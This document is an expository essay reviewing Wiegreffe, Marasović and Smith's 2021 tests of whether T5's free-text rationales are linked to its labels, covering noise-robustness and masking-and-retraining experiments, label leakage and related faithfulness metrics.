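# Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith's tests of whether free-text rationales track model labels

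## Why the authors tested models that answer and explain together

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2021), Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith asked whether a language model's written explanation is linked, inside the model, to the answer it explains. They trained T5, a language model that turns one piece of text into another, to answer questions and explain its answers. The models passed both of their tests for such a link. The explanations may describe how the models reached their answers, but the tests don't establish that they do.

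An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how a model reached its answer, and plausible if it convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that confusing the two is dangerous. They imagine a judge who uses a program to predict whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the program's explanation for its actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge. They also point out that people can't check faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, since researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly and must rely on proxies with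 differing assumptions.

Explanations also differ in form. An extractive rationale consists of words picked out of the input, which is enough for some tasks. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, give the example of a film review containing the words "the acting was terrible", which explain the label "negative". (A label is the answer a model gives to a task.) Other tasks need knowledge that the input doesn't contain. One question in the 2021 paper asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". No words in the question explain why the answer is "have fun", so a person has to supply the reason. One annotator wrote, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." This is a free-text rationale, an explanation in the writer's own words.

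### The tasks and the five models

The hamburger question comes from CoS-E, a dataset of human explanations for a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Rajani, McCann and colleagues presented it in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019). Wiegreffe and colleagues used two versions. Version 1.0 has three choices per question and 7,610 training examples. Version 1.11 has five choices and 9,741 training examples, and its explanations are noisier. Narang and colleagues found that some made no sense, such as "health complications" as the reason for filling a printer with ink.

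Their other dataset was E-SNLI, for which Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) added explanations to roughly 570,000 pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman standing behind a child on a swing, and the second describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The gold label (the answer the dataset counts as correct) is "neutral", because the woman needn't be the mother and the child needn't be a daughter.

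For each dataset the authors fine-tuned five models, all starting from T5-Base, which has 220 million parameters. Their names use I for the input, R for the rationale and O for the output label:

- I→O reads the input and writes the label.
- I→R reads the input and writes a rationale. It never meets a label in training.
- R→O reads a rationale and writes the label. On CoS-E it also gets the answer choices, though not the question.
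- IR→O reads the input together with a rationale and writes the label.
- I→OR reads the input and writes the label, then the word "explanation", then a rationale.

The pipeline (I→R, then R→O) uses two separately trained models with 440 million parameters in total. The first generates a rationale from the input, and the second predicts the label from the rationale. A self-rationalizing model (I→OR) generates both the label and the rationale with 220 million parameters.

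Pipelines are attractive because the model that chooses the label sees only the rationale (and, for CoS-E, the answer choices), so it must have used the rationale. Researchers call such designs faithful by construction. The guarantee is incomplete, though, because a human reader and the model may interpret the same words differently, as Wiegreffe (2022) notes in *Interpreting Neural Networks for and with Natural Language*.

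### A score for rationales

To compare pipelines with self-rationalizing models, the authors needed a number for how good a rationale is. They rejected BLEU, a common measure of word overlap with a reference text, because it correlates poorly with human judgment and because many different rationales can be valid for one question. They started instead from simulatability, which is how much a rationale helps an observer predict a model's output. But their noise test drives models to produce gibberish that no observer could predict, so they swapped the model's output for the gold label. The resulting rationale quality score is a difference between two accuracies:

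rationale quality = accuracy of IR→O − accuracy of I→O

Given only the question and choices from CoS-E v1.0, I→O picks the gold label 69.16% of the time. IR→O, which is also given the human-written rationale, picks it 90.42% of the time, so the human rationales score 90.42 − 69.16 = 21.26 points. Human rationales score 19.09 on CoS-E v1.11 and 7.77 on E-SNLI, where I→O is already 90.95% accurate and has little room to improve.

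Rationales from the self-rationalizing model, I→OR, score −0.86 on E-SNLI, −6.21 on CoS-E v1.0 and −6.06 on v1.11. The negative scores mean that the helper model, IR→O, does worse with these rationales than with none. This can happen because IR→O learned from human rationales, which support the gold label. For example, I→OR might wrongly answer "indigestion" and write a rationale to match. IR→O might have chosen "have fun" from the question alone, but the rationale makes it more likely to choose the wrong answer.

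Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low quality score can mean either a bad rationale or a good rationale for a wrong label. In their results, wrong labels seem to account for much of the low scores. Learning to explain reduces accuracy, so I→OR chooses the gold label less often than I→O does, by 0.14 points on E-SNLI, 4.32 on CoS-E v1.0 and 6.14 on v1.11. Those losses are close in size to the negative quality scores. On CoS-E v1.11, for example, IR→O gets 55.69% right when it reads I→OR's rationales, and I→OR gets 55.61%. The simplest explanation is that IR→O mostly adopts whatever answer the rationale argues for, but averages can't prove this because the two models might fail on different questions.

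This matters for faithfulness because an accurate account of a model's mistake would score lower. Jacovi and Goldberg had advised against using gold labels in tests of faithfulness for much the same reason. Gold labels bring in human expectations of what the model should do, which shifts the evaluation toward plausibility.

One author also scored some rationales by hand and agreed with the automatic score 82.5% of the time. The authors describe the sample as 60 instances from both E-SNLI and CoS-E v1.11. Since 82.5% of 60 isn't a whole number, they probably mean 60 from each, with agreement on 99 of 120. That is a small sample for checking a metric they applied to more than 250,000 instances.

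### The case against pipelines

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith had two objections to pipelines. The first is that I→R has to explain a label without being given the label. They ask the reader to consider a text annotated for several tasks, such as identifying the senses of words and what pronouns refer to. Given only the text, I→R would write the same rationale for every task. In practice, it must predict the label implicitly and then justify that prediction. If so, the real decision may happen inside I→R, and the pipeline doesn't explain it. The claim that pipelines are faithful by construction applies only to the model that comes after I→R.

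To see how much the missing label hurts, they trained R→O on human rationales and then fed it rationales from different sources. The table gives the percentage of gold labels R→O recovered. The last column shows how much accuracy rises when a model reads the input along with the human rationale.

| Dataset | Human rationales | I→R rationales | I→OR rationales | Gain from adding the input to human rationales |
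|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-SNLI | 97.67 | 89.11 | 90.52 | 1.05 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 84.84 | 53.47 | 62.00 | 5.58 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 68.63 | 45.45 | 53.15 | 12.21 |

On CoS-E, rationales from the self-rationalizing model indicate the gold label about eight points more often than those from I→R. On E-SNLI the advantage is only 1.41 points. The authors suggest this is because E-SNLI has some 549,000 training examples and just three labels, so even a model that is never given a label can learn what tends to go with each one.

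They also criticize pipelines for assuming sufficiency, which means that a rationale contains everything needed to choose the label. They tested this assumption with human rationales, to rule out poor machine writing as the cause, and adding the input still helped. In the hamburger example, R→O has to choose among "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" from a rationale saying that a hamburger with friends indicates a good time. It can probably choose correctly in this case, but the annotator wrote the rationale for someone who had read the question, and many CoS-E rationales make less sense without it.

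E-SNLI is the exception, though the cause has little to do with reasoning. Camburu and colleagues asked their annotators for self-contained explanations, and a model given only those explanations predicted 96.83% of the labels correctly. They warned that this wouldn't hold in general. For example, "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "there is a woman in the park" implies "there is a person in the park" and why it contradicts "there is no person in the park."

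Their results also complicate the case against pipelines. When they graded explanations by hand, a model that explained first and then chose a label from the explanation produced correct explanations 49.8% of the time, or 64.27% with an attention mechanism. Their joint model did so 34.68% of the time on the examples it had labelled correctly. The comparison isn't even, because these networks were older and weaker than T5 and the researchers had tuned the joint model for label accuracy alone. Still, the results give reason to doubt that joint training generally produces better explanations.

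The T5 experiments clearly show that pipelines lose accuracy. On CoS-E v1.0, the pipeline gets 53.47% of labels right, compared with 64.84% for the self-rationalizing model (I→OR) and 69.16% for a model that predicts only the label. Someone who wants free-text rationales from T5 on these tasks therefore has good practical reasons to prefer the self-rationalizing model.

### Rationales that repeat the answer

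A rationale can point to the right label simply by stating it, which gives R→O the answer but tells a reader almost nothing. When asked where a man who wants air conditioning during the game would install it, I→OR outputs "house" with the explanation that "a house is the only place that would have air conditioning". Its explanation for the hamburger question is that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". The authors print the model's output for four CoS-E v1.0 questions, and three of the explanations follow this pattern.

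Researchers call this label leakage, and Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had already tried to control for it in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They count an explanation as leaking if a T5 model can predict the label from the explanation alone. By that measure, human explanations leak about 85% of the time on CoS-E and 97% on E-SNLI. R→O has nearly the same accuracy on human rationales, 84.84% and 97.67%, as expected, because the two measurements are almost the same. So the evidence that self-rationalizing models write rationales "more indicative" of the label is also evidence that their rationales leak more. Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since a good explanation often reveals the answer, but they want to know whether the explanation does anything else.

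Their method goes example by example. A simulator model tries to predict the task model's own output, once with the input and explanation together and once with the input alone. An example counts +1 if only the explanation makes the prediction correct, −1 if the explanation spoils a correct prediction, and 0 otherwise. They average these values separately for the leaking and the non-leaking explanations, and then give the two averages equal weight:

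LAS = ½ (average for leaking examples + average for non-leaking examples)

Because the target is the model's own output, a wrong label doesn't count against an explanation that supports it.

Hase and colleagues also tested a T5 design close to I→OR, in which one model learns both jobs and conditions its explanation on its label. On SNLI it scored 4.34, about the same as human explanations at 4.31. On CoS-E it scored −1.31, against 14.73 for humans, even though the simulator predicted its answers 92.31% of the time. The explanations gave away the answer and contributed nothing measurable beyond that. A design that wrote the explanation before choosing a label, as I→R does, scored 3.76 on CoS-E and 0.55 on SNLI. The margins of error overlap on both datasets, so the advantage of joint models over explanation-first designs is much less certain once leakage is under control. (In that design the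 label-choosing model also read the input, which spares it the sufficiency problem.)

The adjustment has its own weaknesses. Three of the authors took the simulator's role on 600 examples, and their scores correlated only moderately (0.29) with the automatic ones. The score is also undefined if every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group is then empty.

In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested several metrics, including the rationale quality score, on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. The quality score was 0.138 for human-written rationales and 0.406 for the sentence "The answer is True", or its counterpart for false. Merely stating the answer scored almost three times as high as explaining it, so the metric isn't measuring explanation.

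Their remedy starts with a small model that predicts the label from the rationale alone, which identifies the words that reveal the label. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible label. They then train an evaluation model on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on whatever changes between them. The RORA score is the average gain in the log-probability of the gold label when this model is given the rationale, compared with a model given only the question. On StrategyQA, the human rationales score 0.115 and the bare answers score 0.038.

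Jiang and colleagues say that RORA doesn't check whether a rationale is true or consistent. It also can't establish faithfulness, because a rationale can add a lot of new information about a label without reflecting how a particular model chose it. Leakage is still a problem with much newer models. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models (2026)*, which examines how useful one model's reasoning is to another, includes a check that gives no credit when the reasoning has already revealed the answer.

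### Why a link is necessary but not enough

Self-rationalizing models may be the practical choice, but nothing in their design makes their rationales faithful. Narang and colleagues, who developed the T5 version, warned that their model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation" instead of giving a true account of its decision. Wiegreffe and colleagues quote this warning and add that I→OR is trained both to choose labels and to imitate human rationales. A large enough model could become good at both without using shared information for them. One part of the network might choose "have fun" because the question mentions friends, while another has learned how people write about hamburgers. The resulting rationale would read well without explaining why the model chose its answer.

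Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith tested for label-rationale association, meaning that the processes producing the label and the rationale are linked inside the model. A faithful rationale requires this link, because if the two processes ran independently, the rationale could match the reason for the label only by chance.

A strong association between label and rationale doesn't show that the rationale is faithful. I→OR writes its label first and can use that label when it writes the rationale. Suppose it picks "have fun" because that phrase was often correct in training, then writes a sentence defending having fun. The rationale would depend heavily on the label, so the association would be strong, but the rationale wouldn't be faithful because it wouldn't describe what led to the label.

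Wiegreffe and colleagues accept this limit and call their tests a "necessary sanity check". To look for a link between a model's label and its rationale, they tested whether noise in the input ruins both at about the same point, and whether the input words that matter for one also matter for the other.

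## Evidence from adding noise to the input

If a single process produces both a model's label and its rationale, disrupting that process should damage both. Wiegreffe and colleagues call this property robustness equivalence and tested for it by adding noise to the input of the self-rationalizing model (I→OR).

T5 converts each piece of text it reads into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. After training had finished, the authors added a separate random number to every entry in these lists:

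noisy embedding = embedding + ε, where ε is drawn from N(0, σ²)

The random numbers average zero, and their variance, σ², sets the strength of the noise. At σ² = 20, a typical entry moves up or down by about 4.5.

At each noise level, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith counted how many labels had changed from the model's original prediction and how many still matched the gold label. They judged the rationales by the rationale quality score, which depends on how much a rationale helps another model predict the gold label. They didn't compare wording because a reworded rationale may be just as good as the original.

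A label and its rationale pass the test if both stay stable or both degrade under noise. They fail if only one stays stable. For example, the model might keep answering "have fun" while its rationale becomes nonsense, or it might switch to "indigestion" and still explain that people are having fun. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith conclude that a model that fails in either way can't be linking its labels and rationales strongly.

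### Results on T5

On CoS-E v1.0, label accuracy falls most between σ² = 15 and 20, and rationale quality is lowest at 20. Most label changes happen between 10 and 20 on CoS-E and between 15 and 30 on E-SNLI. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith conclude that the association between label and rationale is high on all three datasets.

After its minimum, the quality curve rises again even though the rationales keep getting worse. This is probably because only I→OR receives the noise, while the helper model, IR→O, reads the original question along with I→OR's rationale. At moderate noise, I→OR can still write a readable sentence in favor of a wrong answer, which misleads the helper. At high noise, it produces strings of repeated symbols that don't favor any answer, so the helper relies on the question and its accuracy recovers. The minimum is therefore where rationales mislead the helper most, which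 isn't necessarily where they stop making sense.

In both earlier drafts of the paper, from October 2020 and March 2021, the authors instead measured rationales by the accuracy of R→O, a model that has to predict the label without seeing the question. On E-SNLI, labels and rationales both degraded at noise levels between 15 and 30. On CoS-E v1.0, the rationales started to degrade at 5, but the labels only at 10. Read strictly, that gap is one of the two failures, a stable label with an unstable rationale. The authors called it "slightly different behavior" and still concluded that the association was high.

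They may have been right to overlook it. A rationale has more words to get wrong than a label does, so noise could degrade it first even if both depend on the same process. But then a model with linked outputs could fail the test, so passing it isn't strictly a necessary condition for a link.

The outputs for the hamburger question show what the noise does:

| σ² | Label | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
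| 0 and 5 | have fun | Fun is all that people are after |
| 10 | have fun | "eating a hamburger with friends is fun" |
| 15 | have fun | Nearly the first sentence again, plus "while eating a hamburger with friends" |
| 20 | none | Scraps of the question, then "a hamburger is a hamburger" |
| 25 | none | "is the only thing that is", then a row of quotation marks |
| 30 | none | "a indigestion:" over and over |
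| 35 | none | The letter "a" and a row of symbols |

At noise levels of 10 and 15, the rationale changes but still supports the answer, so it counts as stable. At 20, the answer and the rationale both collapse. This fits Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith's conclusion, although steps of 5 are too coarse to show whether one output failed before the other.

### Why the curves might fall together anyway

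Matching curves are weaker evidence of a link than they look, for several reasons. Wiegreffe and colleagues mention two, missing delimiters and wrong labels. Most of the others are inferences from how the test works.

To begin with, the curves are averages. Suppose that at some noise level 50 of 100 labels fail, and so do 50 of 100 rationales. Those totals are compatible with very different results for individual questions:

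| Outcome | Same questions fail | Failures unrelated | Opposite questions fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stable | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Both fail | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Only the label fails | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Only the rationale fails | 0 | 25 | 50 |

The two curves would look the same in every column whether labels and rationales failed on the same questions or on opposite ones. Failure on the same questions would suggest a link, but if they failed on opposite questions, every example would fail the test. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to count the questions where both, only the label, only the rationale, or neither survived, at a noise level where a fair number of outputs survive.

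The quality score isn't well suited to that count. For a single rationale it can only be +1, 0 or −1, and 0 may mean that the helper model could already answer the question. In *REV* (2022), which proposes a score for how much new information a rationale adds, about 60% of 250 rationales that GPT-3 wrote for commonsense questions got a quality score of 0. That leaves it unclear whether those rationales support their labels.

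Labels and rationales might not be linked even if they failed on exactly the same questions. Two unconnected processes that read the same noisy input could both fail, and noise may disrupt some questions more easily than others. At σ² = 20, the output for the hamburger example contains the placeholder markers that stood for missing words in T5's pretraining. The model seems to have stopped doing the task, and if so, the fact that both label and rationale failed is little evidence of how it normally connects an answer to an explanation.

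The separate label-only (I→O) and rationale-only (I→R) models could serve as a control, because no shared process can link their outputs. If their outputs also collapsed at about the same noise level, T5's general tolerance for noise would be enough to explain the match inside I→OR. If they collapsed at clearly different levels, that match would be much stronger evidence that I→OR's labels and rationales are linked.

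Formatting also contributes to the drop in accuracy. When I→OR leaves out the word "explanation" after its label, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith can't tell where the label ends, so they mark it wrong. For one CoS-E question about what to do when communicating with a boss, the correct choice is "transfer of information". At σ² = 20 the output still begins with "transfer of information", but then it repeats the phrase without writing "explanation". They therefore mark the label wrong, as they do for a similar output at σ² = 25.

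Because of this rule, label accuracy falls almost to zero at high noise, even though random guessing among three choices would get a third of the questions right. Some of the steep fall between 15 and 20 may therefore come from lost formatting, while the model's preference for an answer remains partly intact.

### Rationales that follow a wrong label

The two measurements also overlap, because both depend on the gold label. When noise makes I→OR predict a wrong answer, a rationale that supports that answer well lowers the quality score, so the curves can drop together even if the rationales are as coherent as before.

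The experiments in *REV* show that this happens. *REV* applies the same kind of noise to T5 Large, a bigger version of the model, after training it on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with better human explanations than CoS-E. One question asks what is likely to happen if you do housework all day, and the gold label is "get tired". The model answers correctly up to σ² = 10. At 15 it switches to "backache" and writes that backache "is a condition of being tired". At 20 it chooses "boredom" and explains that people get bored easily when they are bored. At 25 it returns to "backache", with a rationale about being unable to move in a straight line. It becomes completely incoherent only at σ² = 30.

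The two scores treat such outputs differently. The REV score measures support for whichever label the model chose, and it does not fall much until about σ² = 20. The quality score measures support for the gold label, so wrong predictions dominate it as accuracy falls. A reader might conclude from the quality score that labels and rationales fail together, or from the REV score that rationales remain good after labels fail. Neither conclusion fits the housework example very well, because the rationale there changes along with the label. That is evidence of a link between the two, and checking for each question whether the rationale supports the model's own label would measure it better than either curve does.

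The link between label and rationale may still be unhelpful, since the rationale may follow from the label already written. In the air conditioning example, I→OR's original rationale for "house" was that it is the only place that would have any. At σ² = 20 the output label is "movie theatre", and the rationale becomes "movie theatre is the only option that is not a movie". Both rationales present the label as the only one that fits, so the model seems to be building a sentence around the word it has just written, regardless of why it produced that word.

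Ambsdorf (2023), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, tried to reduce this kind of dependence in a system that answers questions about images and has a separate module for explanations. The explanation module normally receives the question, the predicted label, and internal features from the module that chose the answer. Ambsdorf removed the question and label step by step, so that the explanation had to rely more on those internal features. On one dataset, the words that influenced the answer and those that influenced the explanation became more alike. The same didn't happen for the images, or on a second dataset, so the benefit of hiding the label is uncertain.

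A more direct check for T5 would replace "have fun" with "indigestion" just before it writes its rationale. If T5 then produced a rationale for "indigestion" just as readily, the written label would be enough to explain the association.

### Models that explain first

Putting the explanation before the answer avoids this problem. Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2021) built a model that does this, RExC, in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*. RExC picks out important parts of the input, uses them to obtain relevant background knowledge, and generates an explanation. A final component uses the input and the model's internal representation of that explanation to choose the answer.

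They repeated the noise test on five tasks, three with text alone and two that also involve images, and report that RExC passes. On E-SNLI, the explanations contribute least at σ² = 25, which is also where accuracy drops most sharply. They got similar results when they added noise to the background knowledge instead of the input. (The value of 25 isn't directly comparable with the values for T5, because different models can have embeddings of different sizes.)

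This extension is useful, partly because RExC chooses its answer from a fixed set, so a missing delimiter can't make a right answer wrong. But RExC uses the explanation to produce the answer, so some association between the two is likely by design. The final component could still rely mostly on the input. Majumder and colleagues also judge the match from average curves.

*REV* includes a version of T5 Large that writes its rationale before its answer, and one example from this model shows changes that an average could hide. The question is what happens when someone doesn't pay attention while bathing, and the gold label is "slip and fall". At a noise variance of σ² = 15, the model still answers correctly, but its rationale has shrunk to "Not paying attention means not paying enough attention to the bathing process." At 20, it answers "reading newspaper". At 30, it answers "slip and fall"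 again, even though its rationale ends in strings of meaningless letters.

The test should catch cases where a correct label is paired with a broken rationale. In this setup, the researchers had the model rate each answer choice and took the likeliest, so the model always produced a valid label and could sometimes be right by luck. One example isn't enough to tell how common such mismatches are.

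### Stable outputs that don't fit each other

Robustness equivalence compares the noise levels at which the label and rationale break down, and a rationale can be stable without supporting its label. Another CoS-E question describes a person using a computer to talk to their granddaughter and asks what the computer might cause for them. The gold label is "happiness". I→OR answers "stress", with the rationale "a computer is used to communicate with a granddaughter". At σ² = 10 and 15, it still answers "stress", and the rationale becomes "a computer is used to talk to people". At σ² = 20, both outputs break down.

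This example passes under the four cases because the label and rationale are stable together and then unstable together. But the rationale doesn't explain why talking to a granddaughter would cause stress. If anything, it fits "happiness" better. The quality score for this example would probably be low even without noise, but the test measures where quality changes, so a rationale that was irrelevant from the start doesn't count against the model.

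Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that future work could extend the test to discrete edits of input words. They cite earlier research on images and clinical data in which attackers manipulated a model's predictions separately from its saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most. Targeted changes can therefore affect a prediction and its explanation separately, and a test that adds random noise isn't designed to find such changes.

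Word edits would also keep the input readable. Changing "with friends" to "alone" in the hamburger question leaves a sensible question but removes a reason to answer "have fun". If the model then switched to "tasty" but its rationale still mentioned friends, the rationale would no longer match the answer, even though the model was working normally. Later researchers have run experiments of this kind on other models.

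## Evidence from the words that matter to each output

If linked processes produce a model's label and its rationale, the input words that matter for one should also matter for the other. Wiegreffe and colleagues call this property feature importance agreement. If T5 has this property and the word "friends" leads it to answer "have fun" to the hamburger question, "friends" should also influence the explanation it writes.

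Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith changed how they measured agreement as they revised the paper. T5 did badly on the test in the October 2020 draft but passed the revised test in the published paper.

### Attributions for labels and rationales

An attribution is a number for each input word that estimates how much the word influenced an output. T5 works with tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith calculated attributions from gradients. Before T5 writes a word, it gives every candidate a score called a logit. The gradient of a logit shows how much that score would change if the numbers in an input word's embedding changed slightly. If a tiny change to the embedding of "friends" would greatly change the logit for "fun", "friends" gets a high attribution.

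The gradient for one input word is a long list of numbers, which Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith had to reduce to one. Adding the numbers lets positive and negative entries cancel, so a gradient of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 sums to 0. The L1 norm adds their absolute values instead, which gives 1.0.

Because I→OR writes its label and rationale as a single string, an input word's attribution for the whole string splits into two parts:

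a(xᵢ) = Σ a(xᵢ; ℓₖ) over label tokens + Σ a(xᵢ; ℓₖ) over rationale tokens

Here xᵢ is the embedding of input word i, and ℓₖ is the logit of the k-th token in the output. The word's label attribution is the sum over label tokens, and its rationale attribution is the sum over rationale tokens. Repeating this for every input word gives one list of numbers for the label and one for the rationale.

### The overlap test of October 2020

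In the 2020 draft, the authors compared the two lists directly. One of their measures was Kendall's τ, which depends only on how the lists rank the words:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The result was near 0, and on average the lists shared none of their top five words.

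Cosine similarity, which also takes the sizes of the attributions into account, was about 0.25. It is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other. It rose to 0.6 when the authors ignored plus and minus signs, but doing so raises the cosine even for unrelated lists. For long lists of unrelated, normally distributed numbers, it would be about 2/π, or 0.64.

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith reported "poor attribution overlap", with some caveats, and concluded that T5 had strengths and weaknesses. That mixed result appears only in this draft, though people often repeat it as the paper's finding.

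Poor overlap doesn't rule out a link, because these gradients miss one way a label can affect a rationale. I→OR generates its rationale from both the question and the label it has just generated. Once the label "have fun" has been generated, a tiny change to "friends" can't alter it, so the gradient measures only the direct effect of "friends" on the rationale. A rationale that merely elaborates on "have fun" might depend heavily on the label and hardly at all on the question. The two lists could then look unrelated even though the rationale follows from the label.

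### Nearly flat gradients

In the March 2021 draft, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith switched to attributions based on the L1 norm. Cosine similarity on the three datasets rose to 0.89, 0.83 and 0.84, which suggested strong agreement, but τ stayed at 0.03, 0.06 and −0.01, which suggested none.

The authors blamed nearly flat gradients. If every word gets about the same attribution, tiny differences decide the ranking. For example, suppose the label attributions for four words are 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, and the rationale attributions are the same numbers in reverse. The rankings are exactly opposite, so τ is −1. But the cosine similarity is

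(2 × 0.28 × 0.22 + 2 × 0.26 × 0.24) / (0.28² + 0.26² + 0.24² + 0.22²) = 0.248 / 0.252 ≈ 0.98

This is an equally good reason to distrust τ and the high cosine. The cosine can be high even when the attributions aren't very flat. For two unrelated lists of positive numbers with the same mean m and standard deviation s, the cosine is about m² / (m² + s²). If s is 40% of m, the cosine is 0.86, which is about what Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith found.

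The lists seem to have disagreed about the top words as well as the unimportant ones. If two rankings of a 20-word input always agreed on the most important word and ordered the other 19 at random, their τ would average 0.10, which is higher than any of the three values in the draft.

### Masking words and retraining

The authors needed another way to find out whether the rankings contained useful information, so they moved to ROAR, which stands for Remove and Retrain. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to evaluate attributions for image classifiers. For T5, it works as follows:

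1. Rank the words in every training and test input by attribution.
2. Replace the top 10% with T5's mask tokens, and make further versions with 20% and 30% masked.
3. Train a new model on each masked training set and evaluate it on the matching test set.
4. Compare its performance with that of a model trained with the same share of random words masked.

If the attributions identify important words, masking those words should do more damage than masking random ones.

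Without retraining, a model may fail on damaged inputs simply because it has never seen anything like them. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in their test images, a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A classifier trained on images with the same damage still reached 63.53%, so most of the original loss came from the images being unfamiliar.

Wiegreffe and colleagues first checked whether the attributions were reliable. They masked words based on label attributions and measured label accuracy, then masked words based on rationale attributions and measured rationale quality. They also used ROAR on CoS-E v1.0 to choose how to calculate attributions, and the L1 norm did better than a simple sum.

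Then they crossed the two measurements to test for agreement. They masked the words that mattered most for the label and measured rationale quality, and masked the words that mattered most for the rationale and measured label accuracy. The results for CoS-E v1.0 were:

| Words masked | Effect on label accuracy | Effect on rationale quality |
|---|---|---|
| Highest label attribution | More damage than random masking (reliability check) | More damage than random masking (crossed test) |
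| Highest rationale attribution | More damage than random masking, but less than masking by label attribution (crossed test) | More damage than random masking (reliability check) |

On E-SNLI and CoS-E v1.11, they likewise report that masking by label attribution damages rationales more than random masking does, and they conclude that the models pass on all three datasets. They plot the results as curves but don't state the size of the differences in the text. The final version also leaves out the overlap figures, in which τ was close to zero.

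The rationale curves are hard to interpret because, as in the noise test, quality falls at first and then recovers. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith therefore count a lower score than random masking as more damage before the turning point, and a higher score as more damage after both curves have turned.

For example, if rationale quality is −8 after masking important words and −6 after masking random ones, the result supports agreement before the turning point and counts against it afterward. With only three levels of masking, it can be hard to tell where a curve turns, and neither rule applies at levels where only one curve has turned.

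### Why the crossed test is easy to pass

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith define agreement as running in both directions, from label to rationale and from rationale to label. But they accept a result "notably different from random" in at least one direction as evidence of similarity in that direction, and they don't say how large a difference has to be to count as notable. CoS-E v1.0 passed in both directions, so accepting a result in only one made no difference there.

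A bigger problem is that both measurements depend on the gold label, as in the noise test. If masking "friends" makes I→OR answer "indigestion" and write a rationale to match, the quality score drops too. Once the reliability check shows that masking certain words leads to wrong labels, rationale quality will very likely fall as well.

This requires the rationale to follow the label, so it is some evidence of a link, but the model needn't use "friends" the same way to produce the rationale as it did to produce the label.

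Crossed masking can also hurt performance even if the label and rationale rely on different words. For example, "hamburger" might matter most for the label and "friends" for the rationale. A retrained model might need both words to infer that people are having fun, so masking either one would hurt both outputs. The model would then pass the crossed test despite this difference, which could explain how the same kind of attribution produced both a τ near zero and a pass.

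Some words are useful for almost any task involving a question. A separate model that sorted questions by topic would probably give "hamburger" a high attribution. Masking that model's top words might well harm T5's labels and rationales more than masking words like "a" and "are", even though the two models are unconnected. As with the noise test, the separately trained label-only (I→O) and rationale-only (I→R) models could serve as a control. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith could have masked words according to I→O's attributions and retrained I→R. If I→R's rationales had worsened as much as I→OR's did, the crossed test would be detecting words that are useful for both tasks, whether or not one model links the tasks.

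Chance may also have affected the results. Hooker and colleagues call it "essential" to repeat the training because retraining can produce slightly different models, and they trained five for each condition. Wiegreffe and colleagues mention neither repeated runs nor a significance test. The CoS-E v1.0 validation set has 950 questions, so two equally good models that get about 60% right could differ by three or four points by chance. On the 9,824 test examples in E-SNLI, chance differences would usually be under a point.

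Repeating the CoS-E experiments would have been fairly quick, because most of those models trained in less than an hour. Most E-SNLI models took around 30 hours.

### Criticism of ROAR

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it changes what the experiment measures. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model they evaluate isn't the one that produced the attributions. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. This argument is reasonable for a single output but less convincing for the crossed test, where the question is whether one particular model uses the same words for two outputs. If a retrained model does worse on both outputs, the masked words contained information useful for both, but the original model may have used it for only one.

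Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) similarly say in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* that retraining evaluates a model architecture and can't establish whether the attributions are faithful for a specific trained model.

Their main criticism concerns redundant words. Given the review "The movie is great. I really liked it," a model might rely entirely on "great", and a good attribution method would rank that word first. But after someone masks "great", a retrained model can learn to use "liked" and do just as well. The attribution would appear to fail although it was correct, so a failure on ROAR is inconclusive.

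Their solution, Recursive ROAR, recalculates the attributions after each round of masking and retraining. Once "great" is masked, "liked" should rank highest and be masked in the next round. On an artificial problem with known important features, this procedure matched the correct answer and ordinary ROAR did not. On a set of long medical records, only the recursive version showed that gradient attributions were better than random.

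Redundancy casts less doubt on the T5 result, because it tends to hide the importance of words and T5 passed anyway. The same is true of another flaw Madsen and colleagues describe, in which masking reveals the label. If "bad" is masked only where it signals a negative review, it remains only in positive ones, and a retrained model can learn that "bad" means "positive". They say this can make an attribution look less faithful than it is, but never more.

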